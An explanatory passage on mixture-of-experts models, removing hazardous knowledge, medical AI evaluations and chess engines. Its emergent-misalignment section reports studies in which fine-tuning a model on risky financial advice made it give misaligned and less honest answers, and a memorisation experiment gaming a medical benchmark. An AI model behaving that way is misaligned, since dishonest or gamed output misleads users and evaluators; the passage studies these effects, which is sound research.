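Suppose a layer has four experts and chooses two, and the token is represented by the vector x = (1, 2). These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

| Expert | Router's row | Score | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.73 | (1, 4) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | – | – |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0.27 | (3, −2) |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −1 | – | – |

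Experts 1 and 3 have the highest scores. Expert 1's weight is e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73, which leaves 0.27 for expert 3. The layer's output is 0.73 × (1, 4) + 0.27 × (3, −2), or about (1.5, 2.4). The layer doesn't run experts 2 and 4 for this token, so they take up memory but add almost no computation.

Real models choose from many more experts. Mistral Small 4, from the French developer Mistral AI, has 128 experts and uses four of them per token. It has 119 billion parameters, of which 6 billion, or 5%, are active at a time. This is higher than the 3% of experts in use because parts such as attention process every token. If everything outside the experts is always active, these shared parts have about 2.4 billion parameters, and the experts have the other 98%. The larger Mistral Large 3 uses a similar share, 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters at a time, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing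 Mistral 3* (2025).

### Whether the experts are specialists

In most models, nobody assigns the experts subjects such as medicine or chess, although the word "expert" suggests that each has one. The router and the experts learn together as the model is trained to predict text, and any division of labour among the experts is a by-product of that training.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, measured how far such a division had developed in five models. They gave each model nine sets of questions on subjects including medicine, law, finance, mathematics and code, and recorded which experts processed each token.

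One of their measures, routing specialisation, shows how unevenly a model uses its experts within a subject. If pᵢ is expert i's share of the work in a layer with E experts, the score is the sum of pᵢ × log(E × pᵢ), averaged over the layers. The score is 0 if all the experts do equal work. If the model always used the same eight out of 128 experts equally for a subject, the score would be log 16, or 2.77 with natural logarithms.

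A subject could score highly on this measure while using the same few experts as every other subject. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured domain isolation, which compares a subject's pattern of expert use with the other subjects' patterns. It is 0 if the patterns are identical and 1 if they have no experts in common. The table shows both scores, averaged over the nine sets.

| Model | Experts per layer (all choose 8) | Routing specialisation | Domain isolation |
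|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 128 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 128 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 128 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| GLM-4.6 | 160 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 256 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The Qwen models divide their work by subject much more than the other two. On medical questions, the largest Qwen model scored 0.99 for routing specialisation, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31. Wang and colleagues call Qwen's approach modular and the others' distributed. But even in the Qwen models, different subjects share many of the same experts, and routing specialisation is far below its maximum.

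The experts also change constantly within a text. In every model the researchers tested, fewer than 1% of ten-token stretches had an expert that stayed active throughout, although this was still more often than chance would predict. Each token in a medical question therefore passes through a different selection of experts, some of which are used more for medicine than for other subjects, rather than the whole question going to one medical expert. A layer that chooses eight of 256 experts has about 400 trillion possible selections, so a model can treat two subjects differently even if no expert is dedicated to either.

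It is not clear that a stricter division would make a model better. More specialised routing was correlated with higher scores in code and mathematics, but in some other fields the correlation was absent or negative. These comparisons involve only a few models, which also differ in size and training.

Wang and colleagues tried to test this directly by fine-tuning Qwen3-30B on medical and legal texts while rewarding the router for using the experts it already tended to choose for those subjects. Accuracy in the two fields rose from 66% to 94.48%. They report this as an absolute gain of 42.8%, but it is 28.5 percentage points, or about 43% of the starting score. They compared the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning, so much of the improvement could come from the additional medical and legal text rather than the routing.

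### Why developers spread the work evenly

Developers want all the experts to be equally busy, which makes it harder to divide them by subject. Operators usually spread the experts over many chips, and if one chip receives far more tokens than the rest, the others have to wait for it. A router can also start sending almost everything to a few experts that happened to improve early, which leaves the others with little to learn from. To prevent both problems, developers use load balancing, which adds a penalty during training for using experts unevenly.

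Training text does not contain equal amounts of each subject. Suppose 70% of it is everyday web pages, and medicine, chess and chemistry make up 10% each. If a model had four experts, divided by subject, and used one per token, the web expert would process 70% of the tokens. For each expert to process 25%, the other three would have to process some of the web pages, and 60% of the medical expert's tokens would not be about medicine.

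The penalty harms specialisation less if it applies to a large, varied batch of text, because the medical expert can be idle during a chess article and busy later in the same batch. But equal use doesn't ensure that experts learn different things. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy the penalty with nearly interchangeable experts.

### Experts trained apart and joined later

Developers can also choose the subject of each part themselves. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture of experts whose parts learn from separate data and never train together. Ai2, a research institute, designed it for organisations such as hospitals that cannot share their data. A hospital would train an expert on its own computers and hand over the expert's parameters but not the hospital's records.

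Each data owner starts with the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of web text. The owner makes a small mixture of two experts, both copied from the public model's feed-forward networks. One copy stays fixed, along with the attention layers, while the other trains on 50 billion tokens of the owner's data. Because every new expert is trained alongside the same public expert, it is easier to combine with other new experts that it wasn't trained with.

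The router can also be assembled from separate pieces, because it has one row of numbers per expert. Each owner starts their expert's row from an average representation of their own documents, then trains it along with the expert. To build the final model, the developers stack the rows and put the experts side by side. They can then improve the router by training it briefly on public documents that resemble the private ones.

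Shi and colleagues tested a version on 24 tasks. It had four experts, one each for public web text, mathematics, educational text and code. They compared it with ordinary mixtures of experts trained on all the data together.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Separate specialists, with the better of two routers choosing one per question | 40.8 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
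| Joint training, same compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 |

Training the experts separately reduced performance surprisingly little. FlexOlmo scored 1.5 points higher than a jointly trained model with the same compute, but that model saw only half the data, because training all the experts together takes about twice as much computation per token. When the joint model saw all the data, it scored 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo. These comparisons cannot separate the benefit of learning the subjects together from that of extra compute or data. The scores also come from only 100 questions per subtask, so FlexOlmo's 1.5-point lead may not mean much.

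FlexOlmo's lead over the separate specialists is larger, partly because its router can combine several experts for one question. FlexOlmo also uses more computation per token than a single specialist. When Shi and colleagues did not train each expert alongside the public one, the average score before the final router training fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

A later version has the public expert and seven experts for simulated private datasets. It has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion at a time, a much larger share than in Mistral's models. This version of FlexOlmo beat the news specialist at writing news (80.7 to 77.7) and the academic specialist on scientific papers. The specialists were still better at code (21.0 to 17.2), mathematics (53.1 to 48.5) and poetry (67.5 to 62.2). However, each specialist did much worse outside its field. The code specialist averaged 30.7 across all the tasks,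 compared with 42.4 for the public model it started from and 52.4 for FlexOlmo.

An operator can also remove an expert without retraining the model. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. This is useful if, for example, a licence for the news articles expires, because those articles affected only the news expert's parameters. In an ordinary model, every document can slightly change any parameter, and there is no simple way to remove its influence.

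Sharing an expert can reveal some of the data it was trained on. When the researchers gave FlexOlmo the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents, it could reproduce a nearly exact continuation for 0.7% of them. The rate was 0.1% for the public model, which had not trained on those documents. For sensitive records, the researchers recommend a training method that mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the expert.

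### Keeping hazardous knowledge separate

Being able to remove one subject matters most when that subject is dangerous. Knowledge of viruses can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon, and a general model learns it along with everything else. A specialised system with no knowledge of biology avoids this problem but cannot help a doctor. Researchers are studying whether they can keep the hazardous knowledge out of a general model, or confine it to a part that only vetted users can reach, without losing much else.

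The simplest method is data filtering, which removes hazardous texts before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 to 9% of the total. A second version used a small language model to restore some harmless documents in the last stage of training.

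Filtering left the models with far less knowledge of the hazardous topics. They did no better than chance on questions that listed no answer options. Further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text did not restore the knowledge, whereas methods applied after ordinary training failed much sooner. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in reading comprehension, common sense or knowledge of subjects outside biology. They warn that removing so much text could still have effects that standard tests miss.

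Filtering training data does not stop a model from using hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt. It can also remove useful knowledge, because hazardous and harmless texts on a subject have much in common. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering as a "blunt instrument" that removes text about a dangerous ability, not just text that teaches it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. How much filtering can achieve in such a field is still an open question.

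In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed all articles labelled as biology from a Wikipedia dataset and trained a model with 254 million parameters on the rest. The removed articles made up 3.7% of the text. Compared with a model trained on all the articles, this model was slightly better at predicting articles on culture, geography and history, which are less related to biology, because it spent more of its training on them. It was worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, evidently because the biology articles had helped with these related subjects.

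Their paper mainly tests an alternative called gradient masking. Training calculates how each parameter should change to improve a prediction. With gradient masking, text labelled as biology changes only a small reserved part of the network, and the developer sets that part to zero after training. Biology text that the labels miss also tends to change mostly the reserved part, because the network already uses that part for biology. Gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for any given level of other knowledge, but the model needed about 5 to 6% more training compute to learn general knowledge equally well.

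### One training run, several models

Gradient masking also lets a developer keep the removable part for some users. Filtering would require training a separate model for every combination of permitted subjects, which is extremely expensive for large models. To avoid this, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues built a network with a small removable module for each sensitive subject (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). Text on virology always updates the virology module but updates the shared core only half the time. With four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, an operator can offer 16 models from one training run by switching modules on and off.

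They scored performance as the share of ordinary training that would give equally good predictions. In a small test on children's stories with four removable topics, the model scored 0.94 on all the other topics, meaning it did as well on them as an ordinary model after 94% of its training. Separately trained, filtered models scored 0.96. The modular model scored 0.95 on the removable topics with the right module switched on, and 0.61 on one of them with its module switched off.

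Roland and colleagues then trained models of up to 5 billion parameters on real scientific text. As the models grew, the gap between their abilities with and without a module widened, while the loss in other abilities stayed small. The research was a collaboration with Anthropic, which calls the results preliminary. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its commercial models and is not sure that it ever will.

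Developers would need to plan for these modules before training begins. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead start with a mixture-of-experts model that is already trained. They add eight new experts to each layer, train the model so that hazardous knowledge moves into these experts, and then delete them. They also suppress some of the hazardous knowledge that remains elsewhere in the model.

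In Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on a test of hazardous biological knowledge from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would score 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. As in the Wikipedia experiment, the loss was greatest in the most closely related subjects. Biology and health made up only 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75% of the loss across the three models the researchers tested.

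But some of the side effects were harder to predict. When Jin and colleagues removed knowledge of cyberattacks from Gemma 4, a Google model, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning later brought it back to 69.9%. The removal is also not permanent. After fine-tuning on general instructions that excluded the life sciences, the score for hazardous biology rose to 42.8% in Qwen3.5 and from 29.6% to 55.0% in another model, Intern-S2. The method still did better than the alternatives. On Qwen3.5, the best alternative had reduced the score to 44.1%, but the same fine-tuning brought it back up to 78.3%.

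### Emergent misalignment

All these methods remove knowledge, which depends on a fairly small set of texts. Behaviour seems harder to separate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for particular behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model can learn a specific scientific fact only from texts that contain it, but can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any precise knowledge. They found that models trained on text filtered for toxic content were not consistently harder to turn back towards harmful behaviour.

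Fine-tuning a model on one task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) credits Betley and colleagues with showing this for models trained on insecure code. The paper also reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the share of its answers that counted as misaligned from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%.

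The researchers partly reversed the change by taking a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty in the original model and adding it to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answered. This reduced the misaligned share to 21–24% and raised the honesty score above its original level. The pattern still worked after the fine-tuning, which suggests that the network uses some of the same internal machinery for honesty on many subjects. If so, dishonesty about finance would be harder to confine to a removable finance module than facts about finance.

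This is a risk when developers make a specialised system by fine-tuning a general model. If a company trained the medical model in the chat product on careless advice, the model might also give worse answers about chemistry. A very small model trained from scratch on one task, such as Mini-Enedina, carries less of this risk because it can barely answer anything else. Improving a general model's honesty in one field might also help in others.

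The damage from fine-tuning does not spread evenly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that some questions bring out much worse answers than others, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps to predict which. A company that tests its medical model on only a few other subjects could therefore miss the problem. Examining the model's internal activity may help the company choose what to test. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on one subject leaves such strong traces in a model's activity that simple tools can identify the subject, although the traces do not reveal how the model's behaviour has changed elsewhere.

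## General models against clinical tools in medicine

Hundreds of thousands of doctors in the United States use clinical chatbots, which answer questions about diagnosis and treatment using medical journals and guidelines. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) describes a dispute that began in June 2026 over whether these products are better than general models. The best known, OpenEvidence, is free for doctors and earns most of its money from advertising. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that doctors asked it more than 42 million questions in October 2026 and that the company is worth $15 billion.

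Of the three main studies, one found that general models gave better answers and two favoured the clinical products.

### The NYU study

The dispute began with a study from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenEvidence and a rival product, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half of the 1,000 questions came from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions like those in the American medical licensing exam. The other half came from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI created, where a grader scores each reply against a list of criteria for that conversation. The general models did better than both clinical tools.

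The *Peer Review File* (2026), published with the final paper, shows that the journal's reviewers were not satisfied. OpenAI had created HealthBench, an OpenAI model graded the replies, and another OpenAI model came first. Both sets of questions are public, so the general models could have learned the answers in training. No doctor had judged any of the replies.

In response, the NYU researchers replaced the single grader with a panel of three models from different companies and added a test with human judges. They asked 12 American physicians to rate the systems' answers to 100 questions that clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT. The physicians didn't know which system had written each answer, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The researchers also switched to newer general models and added AI Overview,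 Google's generated search summary. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 12 June 2026.

| System | Type | Average rating (1 to 4) | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General model | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | General search summary | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical tool | 3.24 | 1–3% |
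| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical tool | 3.17 | 19% |

The general models also beat the clinical tools on MedQA and HealthBench. In the test with real questions, each of the 12 physicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools. The physicians agreed much less about individual answers, scoring between 0.10 and 0.20 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. However, two ratings of the same answer were rarely more than a point apart. The researchers found no significant difference in how often the systems gave harmful or invented information.

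OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84. If the overall rating is a simple average of the four qualities, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three. The NYU researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge.

UpToDate's refusals may have lowered its score even more. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest rating, its remaining answers must have averaged about 3.68, roughly level with Gemini's. A refusal does not help a doctor with a question, but it is a different failing from a wrong answer and may be a deliberate choice for a reference work.

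The researchers reached the general models through an API, a direct connection between programs, but had to type every question for the clinical tools into a web page. A website can add hidden instructions or cut an answer short. They also collected the OpenEvidence answers in September 2025 and February 2026, but all the general models' answers in February 2026. The clinical tools may therefore have been at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to specialisation.

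### OpenEvidence's reply

OpenEvidence accused the researchers of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and of using a seriously flawed method. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that the company also wrote to the editors of *Nature Medicine* asking for a retraction and a public apology. According to OpenEvidence, the researchers had asked for access to its API for a medical AI that NYU was building, and the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that his team stands by the results and disclosed its interests as the journal and the hospital require.

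A hospital that is building its own model may have an interest in showing that it does not need to buy one. This is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study, but it does not mean the ratings are wrong.

The company's other main argument is that general models have been trained on the test questions. Daniel Nadler, its chief executive, told Palmer that the study compared models trained on the answers with one that the company had chosen not to train on them. This is a reasonable objection to the MedQA and HealthBench results, and the reviewers had raised it too, but it does not apply to the 100 questions from NYU's clinicians, which had never been public.

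OpenEvidence complained that the researchers had not been open about how they selected those questions. UpToDate objected that nobody outside NYU can reproduce the test and that the test had no rigorous standard for a correct answer. The researchers released sample questions and the rating scale but not the full set of questions. Releasing everything would have made the test easier to check, but developers could then have trained future models on it.

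### A study with OpenEvidence's own questions

Three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers to run a new comparison. They released their results less than two weeks later. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June. Each physician saw two unlabelled answers to a question in their own specialty and judged which was better in five respects, such as accuracy and the quality of its sources.

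The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 for accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, a win difference of 30.3 points for OpenEvidence. They rated the two about equal in the other 40.3%. The table gives each system's average win difference against the other three.

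| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 38.8 points, in the quality of its sources. GPT-5.5's poor result may be partly due to length, because its answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons and physicians tended to find longer answers more accurate. Length does not explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long.

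None of the authors works for OpenEvidence, and the statistician who analysed the ratings did not know which system was which. But the company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. About half of these had OpenEvidence accounts and may have recognised or preferred its style. OpenEvidence still came first among physicians without accounts, but its lead was smaller.

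### Why the two studies disagree

Each study took its real questions from users of one kind of product. Doctors probably take a question to whichever tool they expect to answer it well, so NYU's questions may suit GPT and OpenEvidence's may suit OpenEvidence. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's clinicians tended to ask short questions, while the other study's questions were far longer.

But the choice of questions cannot fully explain the difference, because both studies also used HealthBench. The general models did better on it in the NYU study, but when Feng and colleagues showed physicians answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence led by 14.1 points in accuracy and by more on the other four criteria.

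AI models graded the HealthBench answers in the NYU study, and they may have favoured models like themselves. The other study tested this by having GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude make the same comparisons as the physicians. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much too highly, but the models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, though often not about the lower places. Replacing doctors with AI graders is therefore probably not enough to reverse the result.

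Several other differences remain. With a fixed list of criteria, an answer scores higher for including particular points, while a physician comparing two answers can prefer one for reasons nobody listed in advance. The studies also used different versions of most of the models. The second study used OpenEvidence through its API, which avoided the problems a website can cause.

### A test of harm

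The third study, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), measured how often following a system's advice could harm a patient. The researchers chose 100 cases from requests that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists at Stanford. They made ten variants of each by changing details that should not affect the advice, which gave 1,100 cases. For the original cases, they listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, and had three physicians rate each one, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

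An answer can do harm by recommending a bad action or by leaving out a necessary one. The score combines precision, the share of the recommended actions that the physicians approved, with recall, the share of the necessary actions that the answer included:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both shares give more weight to actions with more serious consequences. A mild error counts once, a moderate one eight times and a severe one 24 times. Suppose a patient needs three actions, one at each level, so that the weights add up to 33. An answer that leaves out only the mild action has a recall of 32/33, or 97%. If it leaves out only the severe one, its recall is 9/33, or 27%, and its F1 is at most 43% even if everything it recommends is right.

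The researchers' July 2026 version covers 20 recent general and medical language models and four clinical tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. The clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the language models. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. Most of the severe errors were omissions.

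The best language model therefore made potentially severe errors more often than the worst clinical tool. However, the clinical tools are a selected group. A company could join this part of the test only by giving the researchers access to its API, and a company that expects to do badly has little reason to do that. UpToDate, which came last among NYU's systems, is not in this part of the test.

The researchers had earlier typed the 100 original cases into some of the clinical products by hand. Every product they tested both ways scored lower by hand than through its API. They ran the two tests at slightly different times, so product updates could explain part of the difference. But if typing questions into a website lowers a product's score, the NYU study probably underrated the clinical tools.

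Gemini, a general model, graded the answers in this test, which could have favoured general models, but the clinical tools scored higher. Gemini's grades matched physicians' grades about as closely as physicians' grades matched each other.

In a press release, OpenEvidence (2026) told readers to take the study's benchmarks "with a grain of salt" but promoted a result from a separate trial in the same study. When 101 physicians could use any tool they liked for some cases, they used OpenEvidence for 22.3% of their responses and all other outside chatbots together for 19.8%. This shows that many doctors like the product, but it doesn't show that its answers are safer. Doximity had the best score in the safety test and advertised that result. Nadler disputes Doximity's score and told Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, that a rigorous study would not let companies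 request retests of their systems.

| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Researchers at NYU Langone | University researchers, with OpenEvidence running and paying for the survey | Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere, with academic and public grants |
| Real questions | 100 from users of NYU's GPT | 620 from users of OpenEvidence | 100 cases sent to Stanford specialists, plus variants |
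| Judges | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty | An AI grader using physicians' ratings of each action |
| Criteria | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Preference between two answers in five respects | Potential harm from errors and omissions |
| Higher scores | General models | OpenEvidence | Clinical tools |

### What the products have in common

The clinical tools in these studies are themselves built on large language models, so the comparison is not strictly between general and specialised AI. The tools add retrieval from medical sources, instructions about how to answer and sometimes further medical training. One of NYU's reviewers pointed out that OpenEvidence and UpToDate are also generalists of a kind, since they answer questions from every branch of medicine. The companies do not reveal how their products work, so outsiders cannot tell which component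 makes an answer better or worse.

In both June studies, the general models could search the web, so retrieval does not clearly separate them from the clinical tools either. The products differed in whether they searched the whole web or a selected library, and in the instructions they gave their models.

Google's AI Overview shows how much a product's design can matter. NYU's physicians rated this general service 3.27, almost the same as OpenEvidence and well below Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If OpenEvidence were rated lower because it lacks breadth, AI Overview should have done better. Perhaps physicians preferred full chatbot answers to summaries of search results.

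Wu and colleagues also ran the safety test with added instructions, which asked for complete recommendations and gave an example answer. The general models' scores rose, while the clinical tools' scores fell, probably because the tools' developers had already given them suitable instructions. The clinical tools still scored higher, but part of their advantage seems to come from instructions that a user could write in a paragraph.

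The researchers also got better results by using several general models together. One model wrote an answer, and others reviewed it or combined it with their own answers. Teams of models from different companies did better than a model that reviewed its own work, which suggests that different companies' models make different mistakes. The final reviewer had to be a strong model, and a badly arranged team could do worse than its best member. This supports using many models, but they can all be general ones.

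None of the three studies isolates the effect of specialised training. To do that, a study would have to compare a general model with a medically trained copy of it, giving both the same instructions and the same library.

### MedGemma and its general twin

Google's MedGemma models come closer to such a test. The company made them by training its general Gemma 3 models further on medical text and images, so each has a general counterpart of the same size. Its 2025 technical report gives their scores on MedQA.

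| Parameters | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 50.7% | 64.4% | 13.7 points |
| 27 billion | 74.9% | 87.7% | 12.8 points |

Medical training helped a lot when the models were the same size. But the larger general model beat the smaller medical one by 10.5 points, so a company that can afford a much larger model may not need a specialised one. Exam questions are also a limited guide to clinical work, and training on similar questions can raise a score without making a model much more useful to a doctor.

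Wu and colleagues produced an extreme example of this effect. To learn how cheating would look on their test, they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter MedGemma model on the 330 cases and variants they had made public. The model scored almost perfectly on those but clearly worse on the cases they had kept private. Because they deliberately made it memorise the answers, the result is weak evidence about ordinary medical training, but it does show why a specialised model needs testing on questions its developer has never seen.

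MedGemma is the same size as its general counterpart, so its advantage adds no cost per answer, although the additional training does cost money. Google also compared the 27-billion-parameter version with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model. MedGemma scored within three points of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA at about a tenth of the inference cost.

The saving may matter most for medical images, which a hospital produces in large numbers. On chest X-rays from sources outside its training data, MedGemma was 15.5 to 18.1% better than its base model at identifying findings. A hospital can run the 4-billion-parameter version on its own computers, so the images don't have to leave the building. For a task repeated thousands of times with little change, a small specialised model can be the better purchase even if a large general model is slightly more accurate.

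### Choosing the best system available

A doctor with one difficult case usually cares more about the quality of an answer than its price. Among models that aren't built into a medical product, general ones seem to lead. On LiveMedBench, a benchmark built from recent clinical cases, GPT-5.2 scored highest of 38 models, with 39.2%. This low score suggests that new cases are much harder than exam questions, on which a 27-billion-parameter model can score 87.7%.

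Results outside medicine are similar but no better controlled. On the SEE benchmark, 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. With only four specialised models, differences in size or age could easily explain the gap. Results were more mixed in the biology tests of Intern-S1-Pro, because two general models without the specialist's training data did far worse than the specialist.

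The best safety evidence on finished products favours the clinical tools. The safety test covers more systems than either June study, and no company in the dispute supplied its questions. But if these tools run on general models, as at least some probably do, their success is also evidence for general models. The strongest system would then be a general model with a good medical library and careful instructions, and improving the model would improve the system.

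Doctors can use both kinds of tool. Adam Rodman, a Boston physician and a senior author of the safety study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up simple facts, such as the dose of a drug, and asks a general model for a second opinion on difficult cases.

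## Chess, protein structures and olympiad mathematics

A chess engine has far less in common with a general model than a clinical chatbot does. Developers usually don't build chess engines from a language model, and the engines learn from positions instead of text. Specialised systems once had a long lead in chess, protein structure prediction and olympiad mathematics. Chess engines are still far ahead, but general models caught up in mathematics within a year.

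### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine combines a search, which tries sequences of moves, with an evaluator, which scores the positions they lead to. Suppose White can play move A or move B. After A, Black's best reply leaves White half a pawn ahead. The engine then looks at B, and the first reply it tries leaves White three pawns behind. Black might have an even better reply, but B is already worse than A, so the engine can skip the other replies to B.

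Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning. If there are 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 30⁶, or 729 million, ways to play the next six turns. An engine that always tried the best move first would need to score only about 54,000 of the final positions, and it would choose the same move as if it had scored them all. Real engines have to guess which move to try first, so pruning saves them less than this.

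Deep Blue evaluated positions with rules that people had written, as did Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, until 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the small neural network that replaced those rules. The network learned from millions of positions scored by a moderately deep search, so it estimates in one step roughly what such a search would find. It is also very fast on an ordinary processor, because a typical move changes only a few of its inputs and the engine recalculates only the parts they affect.

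The network raised Stockfish's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, by about 90 points. A player rated d points above an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 90 points is therefore worth about 63% of the points, 200 points about 76%, and 1,000 points 99.7%.

Leela Chess Zero, another open-source engine, uses a much larger network than Stockfish and examines far fewer positions. *Evolution of a Chess Fish* gives speeds of about 100 million positions a second for Stockfish and 75,000 for Leela on the same site's hardware. According to the Stockfish 19 announcement, Stockfish's network was trained on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had scored. This is a kind of distillation from one specialised system to another.

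### How well general models play

General models were very weak at chess until recently. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only one model tested, OpenAI's o3, played better than the average chess.com user, who is rated about 611. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) found much stronger play less than a year later. They had each model play 32 games against engines of different strengths and estimated its rating on the scale used by Lichess, another chess site. The table also includes Queen, a small chess model they built.

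| Player | Estimated Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

These ratings are approximate because each is based on only 32 games, but Gemini and Sol clearly play at the level of strong amateurs. Gemini's move avoided a serious mistake in 89% of 1,000 positions from human games.

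Newer general models are probably better still. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 39 general models play each other at ten games. In chess, Gemini 4 Carbon was rated 1648 and GPT-6 Astra 1437, so Carbon should score about 77% of the points against Astra. These ratings can't be compared with the Lichess ratings, because the researchers set the weakest model's rating to 0 and included no engines or people. Across all ten games, which include poker and bargaining, Carbon was rated 197 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the researchers work for Google, which makes both Gemini models, but chess results leave less room for bias than a grader's opinion.

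General models are still much weaker at chess than Stockfish. Carlini (2026) puts Stockfish's rating at about 3700 in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*. Ratings from different scales aren't exactly comparable, but even with a gap of 1,000 points, a general model would draw about one game in 160 and lose the rest.

### Fifteen million parameters on a Mac mini

In *When Smaller Models Win*, published on O'Reilly's site in August, Rosenblat (2026) uses chess to argue for small specialised models. He points out that most of a general model's parameters and training go to abilities that don't help it play chess. He also says general models break the rules on almost every move, which is no longer true of the strongest ones.

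Rosenblat trained his own chess model, a language model with 15 million parameters, from scratch on a Mac mini. It correctly predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time. A typical position has around 30 legal moves, so random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. He thinks he could improve the result with a larger model and a better way of splitting moves into tokens.

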